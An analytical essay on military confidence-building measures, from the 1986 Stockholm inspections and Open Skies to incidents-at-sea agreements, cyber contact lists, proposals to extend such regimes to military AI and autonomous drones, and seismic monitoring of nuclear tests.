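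The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, two months after NATO's Able Archer exercise. Seven days later NATO proposed 45 days' notice of exercises, yearly forecasts, compulsory invitations to observers and on-site inspection. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), delegates spent most of the next eighteen months arguing about whether to adopt concrete measures at all, because the Soviet Union preferred general declarations. The Soviet Union accepted inspection only in late summer 1986. The delegates then stopped the conference clock on 19 September, their deadline, and finished on the 22nd.

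The new rules covered the whole European part of the Soviet Union, as far as the Urals. They also barred a state from holding an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed the exercise by 15 November of the previous year, or one with more than 75,000 unless it had given notice a year before that. A government that wanted to mass an army quickly would therefore have to break a public promise.

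The Stockholm rules would have required NATO to announce the arrival of the 19,000 American soldiers it flew to Europe for an exercise in 1983, if they came as a division or at least two brigades. The Helsinki agreement made announcing such movements optional. But the part of the exercise that later caused most concern, in which headquarters staff rehearsed a nuclear release, would have fallen outside both agreements because they applied only to troops in the field.

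The Vienna Document of 1990 (OSCE, *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, 1990) added yearly exchanges of data on forces, budgets and planned weapons. It also allowed a state that saw unusual military activity to demand an explanation, due within 48 hours. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the first state could call a meeting with the other state, or with all members, within another 48 hours.

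### An inspection from request to report

Suppose a government sees on satellite pictures that a neighbour has gathered several hundred tanks in a training area without announcing it. Under the Stockholm rules, which the 1990 document kept almost unchanged, the government sends the neighbour an inspection request. The request gives the reasons, the coordinates of the area, the preferred point of entry and whether the team wants to look from the ground, the air or both. All other member states receive a copy.

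The neighbour cannot refuse or delay an inspection on the grounds that the reasons for it are poor. It can refuse if it has already accepted three inspections that year, or one from the requesting state. Otherwise it must reply within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request.

Up to four inspectors may come. They have diplomatic immunity, bring their own maps, cameras and binoculars, and can split into two groups. They have 48 hours in the area and can go back to any part of it as often as they like. Officers of the host country accompany them throughout, and the host pays for most of the visit. If the inspectors fly, they choose the route, speed and altitude. The host can keep them out of sensitive installations and out of vehicles, ships and aircraft, but it may not close a whole training ground to prevent an inspection. Afterwards the inspecting state sends a report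 to every member.

Observers at an announced exercise have much less freedom than inspectors, who choose where to look. Each state may send two observers, and they follow the host's programme of daily briefings and guided visits. Inspectors' findings are therefore better evidence.

These time limits suit inspections of large forces, because an army can hardly remove several hundred tanks and their crews in 36 hours without leaving traces. Four people with binoculars can establish roughly how many there are, but not what orders the crews will receive next week.

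### Open Skies

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet government saw this as an attempt to legalise espionage. President George Bush revived the idea at the end of the Cold War, and in 1992 states signed the Treaty on Open Skies, which entered into force in 2002. It let each party fly unarmed aircraft over the entire territory of the others, including the parts of Russia beyond the Urals that the Vienna Document did not cover.

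The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Major Instruments of European Conventional Arms Control* explains how the parties to the Open Skies Treaty limited what observation flights could reveal. Aircraft could carry only certified cameras, infrared sensors and radar, and all parties had to agree to any new technology. The images had to be good enough to recognise major military equipment. Each state had to accept a yearly quota of flights over its territory and could make the same number over other parties. Any other party could buy the images. These rules were a practical way to balance transparency and security, since the parties had agreed in advance how much an observer would see. They also helped governments without satellites, which otherwise had to rely on what the United States chose to show them.

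The Open Skies Treaty was legally binding, but both the United States and Russia left it. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, gave the required six months' notice in May 2020 and left that November. Russia then asked the remaining parties, most of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass images from their flights to Washington. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021. The other parties can still fly over one another, but the treaty no longer covers the two countries whose forces had mattered most.

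### Cause or consequence of the thaw

Lachowski and Rotfeld write that people "generally and rightly" regard the European measures as a success. They point out that talks on cutting troops in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1987 and failed, while confidence-building measures continued and expanded. In her preface to Lachowski's *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (2004), Alyson Bailes, then director of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, credits the measures with easing tension between the blocs and helping the Soviet Union to end without a military clash.

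The order of events gives more support to the opposite view, that the measures followed better relations. The Helsinki rules had been in force for eight years when Able Archer took place, and relations had deteriorated badly in that time. At Stockholm, NATO's proposals of January 1984 were close to what everyone signed in September 1986. In between, Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November. According to the State Department's history, their meeting gave the talks political impetus. Lachowski himself thinks it arguable whether the measures led to the 1990 treaty limiting tanks and other conventional weapons in Europe, and attributes the treaty to political change and the peaceful revolutions in the East.

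Accepting inspection was better evidence of Soviet intentions than a change of leader, which did not by itself reassure people who had heard Soviet leaders talk of peace before. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before given a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep in its territory. NATO countries gave up less, because journalists already covered their exercises. Inspectors who could arrive at 36 hours' notice might have spoiled a surprise attack, so Soviet consent suggested that Moscow was not planning one, although it could withdraw that consent later.

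A statement at a US congressional hearing held after the agreement, transcribed in the Helsinki Commission's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence and Security Building Measures* (2016), welcomed inspection as historic but promised to watch "if and how" Moscow carried it out. A Western diplomat quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* expected the Soviet change of mind to affect other East–West talks. In December 1987 the two superpowers signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that provided for far more intrusive inspections. The Stockholm precedent may have made these inspections easier to accept, though Gorbachev might well have accepted them anyway.

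Most plausibly, political change in Moscow made the measures possible, and inspections then helped other states believe in the change. It is hard to say how much the inspections added, because we can't observe a Europe with Gorbachev but without the Stockholm Document, and any fall in fear after 1986 has many other possible explanations, including the withdrawal of Soviet divisions.

Later cases show that the measures can have some value without a general improvement in relations. Hungary and Romania, which had a long-standing dispute over the Hungarian minority in Romania, agreed in 1991 to let each other's aircraft fly over their territory. In 1996 the parties to the Bosnian war accepted measures modelled on the Vienna Document within months of the end of the fighting, and Lachowski and Rotfeld found that these were working fairly well. But foreign troops were keeping the peace, so the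 former enemies did not have to depend on the measures for their safety.

### Staying under the threshold

Armies shrank after the Cold War, so notification rules written for whole divisions covered less and less of their activity. According to an article the OSCE published in 2010, the troop movements before the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 were too small to require even an invitation to observers. Inspections could not fill the gap, because states tended to use up the three allowed each year soon after New Year, and nobody had a right to inspect for the rest of the year.

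Thresholds also give governments an incentive to report one large exercise as several smaller ones. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad, 300 below the threshold at which they would have had to invite observers. Western governments put the real number several times higher, because they counted drills that Russia was holding at the same time under other names. Two drills count as one exercise if they come under a single operational command, but outsiders can seldom prove that they do.

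Another gap is in the text itself. A government need not give 42 days' notice of an exercise if the troops involved have had no warning of it. It can announce the exercise when it starts, and must invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. The exception is reasonable because a commander cannot test how fast a unit responds if the unit has six weeks' warning, but it is just as useful to an attacker. In late February 2014, as Russian soldiers were taking control of Crimea, President Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia.

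Governments knew about these weaknesses, but Russia and NATO never wanted to fix them at the same time. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), Russia proposed changes several times before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed little interest because Russia had suspended the treaty limiting conventional forces. Later in the decade, NATO wanted changes and Russia refused. The 2011 revision ended an eleven-year deadlock, but its changes were mostly procedural.

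### Ukraine

In March 2014 Ukraine used the risk-reduction chapter of the Vienna Document to invite foreign observers. Unarmed officers from about 30 countries came, but armed men at checkpoints kept them out of Crimea. The following month separatists in eastern Ukraine seized a German-led inspection team and held it for eight days. Such tools had become a way to document Russia's actions for third parties. The U.S. State Department saw them in this period partly as a way to "provide transparency on Russia's provocative actions" and to assure allies.

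Routine inspections continued even between states that deeply distrusted each other, which still found it useful to count each other's troops. The encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document* records that Russian inspectors visited Scotland in 2015.

In April 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine, several states demanded explanations under the Vienna Document's 48-hour procedure. Russia announced later that month that the troops would go home, but there is no evidence that the procedure was the reason. The states tried the procedure again in December, during a larger build-up. In January 2022 Russia suspended its participation in the Vienna Document, citing the pandemic. Ukraine made a further request on 11 February. Russia did not answer within 48 hours, according to another version of *Vienna Document*, and Ukraine called an emergency meeting.

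Russian troops had arrived in Belarus for a joint exercise, and Belarus maintained that the numbers were below the threshold. It was more forthcoming than Russia and agreed with Ukraine on visits. On 24 February 2022, Russian forces invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus.

Russia's silence was an accurate warning, but it added little because Western governments had by then been publishing their own intelligence about the build-up for weeks. The episode also shows a limit to the value of Moscow's consent to inspections in 1986. Inspections hinder an attacker most in the last weeks before an attack, and a politically binding agreement lets it stop cooperating then.

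Russia left the regime for good in March 2022. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (December 2025) adds that Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the document only in part. Germany and 33 other states put forward the last plan to modernise it in 2019, but Russia rejected it. Other members still exchange data and inspect one another in large numbers. At the start of 2026, the regime therefore worked mainly among countries that have little reason to fear each other.

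### From tanks to military AI

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto 2025) proposes using parts of this regime for AI. Nicolò Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, does not expect governments to amend the document soon. He suggests that they voluntarily apply some of its provisions to AI, and that states in other regions copy those provisions. He considers only AI in the kinds of equipment the document already covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, and leaves out warships and the command of nuclear weapons.

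Miotto argues that inspecting the software will not work. States would not reveal the flaws of their best systems to an adversary, and researchers are unsure how to test whether such systems behave as intended, so an inspector might not know what to look for even with full access. He would therefore focus on the machines and their purpose. If a country sends AI-navigated drones to patrol its border, he argues, its neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drones are there.

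The provisions on defence planning are the easiest to apply to AI. States already tell each other about their budgets, doctrines, training and planned purchases, and Miotto proposes that they include military AI. Research on cyber security suggests that even unfriendly states will exchange doctrines. But an AI budget is much harder to define than a number of tanks, because a ministry can list the same program under logistics or intelligence, and other states have no way to check.

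Miotto proposes discussing these reports at the OSCE's seminars on military doctrine, which bring together chiefs of staff, diplomats and academics. The value of such discussions depends on who attends. In February 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security and Human Rights Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document* page reported that high-level Russian delegates had stayed away from the seminar for the first time.

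The rule on hazardous incidents also fits AI. Each state names a contact point and is supposed to inform the others quickly if its forces are involved in a dangerous incident. If an AI-guided drone strayed across a border because its navigation had failed, its owner could say so without showing any code. Miotto also proposes that states share the place, the type of equipment and the kind of failure through the OSCE's communications network, so that others could learn from it. This is probably the most useful part of his proposal, for the same reason that a warning about a stray missile is useful. The receiving state would still have to decide whether to believe that the drone malfunctioned, because a government probing its neighbour's air defences would give the same excuse.

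Demonstrations of new weapons suit AI less well than Miotto hopes. Under the Vienna Document, a state that deploys a new type of major weapon must show it to the other participating states. Miotto imagines a government displaying an armoured vehicle that plans its own route while keeping the algorithm and training data secret. Some governments would probably agree, since armies like to show off their equipment. But the host would choose the vehicle, the route and the weather, so observers would see what the vehicle can do in favourable conditions. A software update can also change what an old vehicle does without making it a new type, and the state would then have no duty to demonstrate it.

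Miotto considers the observation of military activities too intrusive for states to extend to AI. A more basic problem is that the regime relies on thresholds and headcounts, which suit troops and equipment but not software. Nine thousand soldiers need space and food and leave tracks, and an inspector who finds 300 tanks where the host reported 100 knows the report was false. But two identical tanks may run entirely different software, and a government can copy a program to a thousand vehicles overnight without moving any of them. No number of copies marks the point at which a neighbour should begin to worry, and an inspector who arrived 36 hours after requesting a visit could find that the host had already replaced the program.

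## Hotlines, naval incident agreements and cyber contact lists

Hotlines and incident agreements disclose far less in advance than the inspections that let European states count a neighbour's tanks. They let a government warn or question a rival once something has happened, and some add a few rules that make a dangerous event less likely. Messages sent through them, such as a warning about a stray missile, reveal little about the sender's intentions but can quickly correct a false belief, provided someone answers.

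### The Moscow–Washington link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. Khrushchev had later messages read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters, not the red telephone usually shown in films. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language, and the written messages gave translators a text to work from and leaders time to think before they replied. Both sides encrypted their messages with single-use tapes, which revealed nothing about their other ciphers. Operators sent test messages every hour, the Americans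 on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones.

Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The two governments exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, by mistake, and a US carrier sent aircraft towards it. Soviet crews shadowing the American fleet could have taken this as a sign that the United States was entering the war. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. An American government planning to intervene might have sent the same message, but Soviet ships could check it by watching where the aircraft went.

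The link was less useful when one side had something to hide. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan president, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for them. Carter publicly called the answer misleading.

Military channels have also lapsed when they were most needed. According to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026), high-level contact between the US and Russian armed forces stopped in autumn 2021, months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The two countries' defence ministers still telephoned each other occasionally during the war, and in February 2026 the countries agreed to restore high-level military contact.

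### Rules for ships that shadow each other

In the 1960s, Soviet and American crews met at sea far more often than their leaders exchanged messages. Captains on both sides steered at opposing ships to force them to turn away, bumped them, aimed weapons at them in mock attacks and shone searchlights at their bridges. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the American carrier Essex in May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

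The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, when relations were improving. Naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical nature of the talks and their distance from politics. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

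A carrier has to hold a steady course while it launches and recovers aircraft. If a rival's ship cuts across its path, the captain may have to turn away, which could leave pilots with nowhere to land, or risk a collision. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of vessels launching aircraft or refuelling at sea, and not to hinder the manoeuvres of a formation. Neither ships nor pilots may simulate attacks. Ships also may not launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop anything hazardous near them.

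The agreement still allows ships to follow the other fleet to spy on it. The shadowing ship only has to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and not "embarrass" the ship it is watching, a nautical term for forcing it to take evasive action. Both navies could therefore accept the rules without giving up intelligence gathering or revealing where their ships were going.

The two navies also adopted special signals for use between their ships. *Lifesaving signals*, a chapter of a US Navy training text, gives the examples of IR1, which means that the sender is doing oceanographic work, and IR2, which means that it is towing survey equipment. A captain who reads IR2 can steer around the equipment.

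The agreement requires a public warning, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that endanger ships or aircraft, such as firing a missile into the sea. If an incident occurs, each navy informs the other through the naval attaché at its embassy. According to FAS, the delegations discuss the year's incidents at an annual meeting. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that also banned mock attacks on merchant ships.

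The Soviet delegation had wanted the agreement to specify minimum distances. The Americans refused, and both sides settled for general rules of conduct. A fixed distance is easier to check because radar can show whether an aircraft came within 500 metres, whereas captains can disagree about whether it stayed "well clear". But a fixed limit would also have let one navy push the other's patrols away. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* reports that Russian officials were still asking for minimum distances in 2016 and that the US Navy still opposed them.

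### Fewer incidents

Two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 to 40 a year, according to Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral cited by Pedrozo. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, judged in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, although both navies had grown since then.

Other things had changed between 1972 and 1974. The Naval Institute article lists the Vietnam War among the causes of the earlier incidents, because it brought American and Soviet ships close together, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Relations between the superpowers had also improved, and *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (Bahney, Reiber and colleagues, 2021) treats the agreement as a result of that improvement. Governments also tend to sign such agreements after unusually bad years, which are often followed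 by better ones even without an agreement.

Lehman's remark suggests that incidents did not multiply when the thaw ended, as they should have if the thaw had been the whole explanation, though he was judging an arrangement run by his own navy. An earlier test came in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in another Arab–Israeli war. Pedrozo reports that the two navies had no serious incident and partly credits the agreement.

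The best evidence that the agreement changed behaviour is that particular practices stopped or changed after one side complained about them. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts a 1983 press conference at which Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviet side complained about how American fighters approached its bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. A general improvement in relations would not explain such specific changes as well. The agreement therefore probably caused some of the decline, but nobody can say how much of the fall from 100 to 40 it caused.

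Naval officers ran the agreement's reviews. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers this one reason the agreement succeeded, since some of those officers might later have to apply the rules at sea. An admiral who had commanded a destroyer could tell an honest misjudgement from a deliberate provocation, and could give orders to his own fleet.

### The reviews in bad years

In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship Harlan County to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans alleged that Soviet ships and aircraft committed six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The chief of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow in May.

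M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser at the Pentagon, argued against this on the grounds that the Soviets could claim the Americans had breached the accord and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule but declined the lavish social programme outside the city. Winkler writes that their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

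The reviews of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were cordial, but the entertainment was very modest. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, whereas in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. This let the United States show its displeasure while keeping the channel open. The reviews were meant to be annual, but the Naval Institute article mentions breaks of several years at other times.

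The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement applied only to the high seas, so it did not settle what the law of the sea allowed in territorial waters. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, to assert a right of passage, and Soviet frigates deliberately bumped them. The two governments resolved the dispute in September 1989 with a joint statement that warships may pass through territorial waters without asking permission. Pedrozo argues they could agree because both had global navies that benefited from free passage.

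After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Congress restricted cooperation with the Russian armed forces, but the naval reviews continued. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. Admiral John Richardson, then chief of the US Navy, told reporters that the Americans had used that year's review to explain that such behaviour was unhelpful, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). In February 2017 Russian aircraft made similar passes at another destroyer, and in November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft.

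So complaints that had worked in 1983 had less effect after 2014, most likely because the later flights were meant as a message. A review can stop what a reckless pilot does on his own initiative or what an admiral tolerates from habit, but it can hardly stop something the leadership wants done. Delegations met again in July 2019 and May 2021. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) called the July 2019 talks a professional discussion. The May 2021 review was still the most recent when Anthony, Su and Saalman published *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023).

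Russia has similar agreements with 12 NATO members, but not with Denmark. In October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen complained that the Danes had refused to discuss one. *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (Карташов, 2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, gives the embassy's account, in which a Danish military helicopter came within 10 metres of a Russian warship in June and the corvette Soobrazitelny fired two signal flares towards another helicopter in September. The proposal is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because Russia would gain safety for its ships and some diplomatic standing while giving up hardly anything. An agreement might still make the Baltic safer if Russian commanders kept to it.

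### American and Chinese lines

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It committed them to hold talks on safety at sea, but contained no rules of conduct like those in the 1972 agreement. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about seventy miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. In the first hours the American ambassador could not get Chinese officials to take his calls. The forum set up under the 1998 agreement did not hold a special meeting on the collision until September.

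Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 US-China agreement, opposed replacing it with a copy of the 1972 US-Soviet one, mainly for a legal reason. A coastal state has rights over fish, oil and other resources in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. China maintains that foreign military surveillance in this zone is a hostile act, while the United States regards it as lawful. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that each could watch the other and needed only to make encounters safer. China wants the surveillance to stop, and safer encounters would make it easier to continue.

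China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. On this view, some risk of an accident is useful to China because it may deter American patrols, so China would lose a possible deterrent if a confidence-building measure removed that risk.

Pedrozo also doubted that a navy-to-navy agreement would cover the right ships. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. Two of them were cargo ships, which tried to snag the Impeccable's towed cable and then stopped in front of the ship. A signal warning of equipment in the water would have helped them target the cable. Pedrozo also argued that the Chinese navy was too small to be treated as an equal, but that argument is much weaker now that it is the largest in the world by number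 of ships.

In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Also in 2014, more than 20 navies, including those of both countries, adopted a voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Anthony and colleagues point out that nobody measures compliance with the code and that it does not apply to coastguards. In 2016 Singapore proposed extending it to coastguards, but China resisted.

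The rules did not prevent a sharp rise in dangerous flying. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over two years, more than in the decade before. The rise began almost a year before China suspended the maritime talks, so the suspension can't have caused it. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. American commanders reported a marked improvement after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, though the maritime talks did not resume until April 2024. This suggests that Chinese pilots were following orders and that the talks made little difference.

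Telephone lines had the same weakness. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct line since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused the call, saying that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for it. China therefore treats contact as something to grant when relations are good and withdraw in protest, whereas in 1980 the Pentagon protested by cancelling only the dinners that accompanied its naval talks with the Soviet Union. Anthony and colleagues found that hotlines between China and its South-East Asian neighbours had reportedly played no major part in handling the many incidents in the South China Sea since 2016.

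China and the United States held frequent military talks in 2026. A maritime working group met in Hawaii in May, and a group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The year's main maritime meeting followed in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two sides reviewed how each had applied the rules for encounters and agreed on topics for 2027. In its account of the Washington meeting, which Global Times (2026) also published, the Chinese defence ministry referred to carrying out the two presidents' consensus.

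These accounts list subjects but don't give the number of incidents or mention any complaint or change in procedure, so they offer nothing comparable to Lehman's report of 1983. Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen during the Shanghai talks. The meetings show that both leaders wanted contact in November 2026, but China's willingness to answer the telephone after the next collision will be a better test.

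### Contact lists for cyber incidents

A government whose power grid fails may not know whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or a foreign army, whereas after a collision at sea both governments know whose ships were involved. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use an existing link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for warnings about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used the link on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election, but it had no reliable way to find out whether the warning changed anything.

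The OSCE adopted eleven voluntary cyber measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. Under the first list, members share their views on threats, explain how they organise their defences, hold consultations to reduce misperceptions and name people to contact. The 2016 additions include protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and reporting weaknesses in software. Nearly all members have named contacts, and OSCE staff send test messages to see who replies.

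Suppose that a hospital's computers fail and technicians trace the attack to a server in another country. The victim's government can send the server's address to that country's technical contact and ask for help. If criminals have rented the server, the other government may shut it down. If its own intelligence service is responsible, it can deny involvement or not reply. The victim's government would learn little from a denial, and silence may only mean that the contact has changed jobs, which the test messages help to rule out.

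Nobody used this contact network to announce the cyber attacks that accompanied Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the ground attack, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. They also cut off internet users elsewhere in Europe and remote access to thousands of German wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to Russia that May. Contact lists are meant to prevent misunderstandings, and this attack was intentional.

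The OSCE kept maintaining and testing its cyber contact list after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In July 2023 a United Nations working group that included Russia, Ukraine and the United States approved a new worldwide directory of contact points by consensus. Russia was among its strongest supporters. The directory opened in May 2024, and more than 100 states had joined by the end of that year. Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. UN staff check the entries about every six months by sending a short message, known as a ping.

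Enemies agreed to the cyber contact directory in wartime, but they gave up very little by doing so. A state that joins discloses a few names, telephone numbers and email addresses. It does not promise to answer questions truthfully, and outsiders cannot check whether it has. The number of members and the replies to pings show whether states can be reached through the directory, but not whether any state has called off an attack or believed a denial because of it.

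In September 2020, President Putin offered the United States a more ambitious cyber agreement, modelled on the naval one. Bahney, Reiber and Brandon Williams argue that the model does not fit. They say cyberspace has no equivalent of the high seas, since every server belongs to someone and stands on some state's territory. Hackers who meet in the same network do not physically endanger each other, as ships can. The main American complaints also concern deliberate acts, such as theft and election interference, which rules against accidents would not address.

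Alexander Klimburg, who argues the opposite case in the same publication, agrees that Western governments had good reasons to dismiss Putin's offer, but thinks a multilateral version could work. He looks for cyber equivalents of the acts described in the naval text. He compares leaving large encrypted files in a power company's network, with no intelligence value, to aiming a gun at a passing ship. In his comparison, scanning a network so aggressively that its defenders fear an attack is like blinding a helmsman with a searchlight, and an intrusion that makes a foreign ministry disconnect itself from the internet is like "embarrassing" a ship.

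The comparisons are ingenious and identify behaviour that frightens defenders without being an attack, but the naval rules depended on seeing the other ship. A captain could photograph a Soviet destroyer crossing his bow, and the admirals could look at the picture together. A government that complains about files planted on its power grid's computers must first show who put them there, which may reveal how it watches hackers, and the accused can still deny responsibility.

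### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Drones and robotic ships are easier to see. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for them in CNAS (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. States would agree on how such machines should behave near other forces and share information about the machines. The aim is to prevent accidents and reduce doubt about whether a person intended what a machine did.

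Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes the agreement as a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. The agreement could build on the US–China maritime talks, which are much older than the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026. In a 2024 report for CNAS, Thomas Shugart proposes US–China confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems and expects that two such prominent states could draw in others.

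The idea has received little detailed study. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an agreement was feasible, which helped pay for a workshop of officials, company staff and scholars. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* quotes one participant who believed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right because the technology is good enough for armies to want it, but its future form can still be influenced.

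The proposal regulates visible conduct, which is the most useful feature of the naval model. An observer can see a drone boat cut across a destroyer's bow without knowing how the boat's software works. The machines would also operate in international waters and airspace, where rules of the road already exist. States would not have to limit how many machines they build, and would have to disclose little more than they did in 1972.

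Naval officers had a personal reason to follow the rules, since their own crews could drown. A government that loses a drone loses money but no crew, so it may send drones on riskier missions, and its rival may be readier to attack them. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans had to bring it down in the water. Defence ministers spoke the next day and the incident did not escalate. Incidents with no one on board may be more frequent and less likely to cause a war, so an agreement covering them would be easier to break and less urgent to keep. This changes if the drone is armed or hits a ship with a crew.

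Adapting the signals to ships without crews would take more work. The 1972 codes let one captain tell another what he was doing, and both understood why it mattered. A robotic ship would have to recognise such a signal and respond as a careful captain would, even in situations its designers did not foresee. States could agree on a light or radio message to show that a vessel has no crew, so that others would know not to expect human judgement. But an attacker could also use that message to identify ships he could ram without killing anyone.

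The annual review may be the hardest part to copy for drones. Lehman could promise that American pilots would approach bombers differently because pilots follow orders. An admiral can order a change to a drone's software, but engineers may not know whether the new version will behave as intended in every encounter. To prove that a dangerous turn was a malfunction, the drone's owner might have to hand over sensor records that show how the drone recognises other ships, which would help an enemy deceive it.

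The naval reviews could work without establishing why something had happened. One side described a practice and asked the other to end it, and both could see over the following year whether it had ended. Two states could handle problems with drones in the same way, which would let the owner keep its code and records secret. Its rival would judge the repair by how the drones behaved at sea.

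## Scientists measuring nuclear tests together

A nuclear bomb that explodes several hundred metres underground leaves outsiders almost nothing to see. Other countries can detect the tremor, but earthquakes cause tremors too. From 1958, American and Soviet scientists met repeatedly to work out what they could prove from such tremors. They had to tell a bomb from an earthquake to police a ban on all tests, and to police a limit on the size of tests they also had to estimate a bomb's yield, the energy it releases, from thousands of kilometres away.

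### The 1958 Conference of Experts

An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so its first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground first rises at some stations and drops at others. A clear downward first movement at even one station therefore rules out a bomb. In 1958 this was the only way of telling the two apart that scientists on both sides accepted. But background noise can hide the start of a faint wave, and a station's readings can be faked. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount a Western objection that a host country could make a bomb look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in a seismograph.

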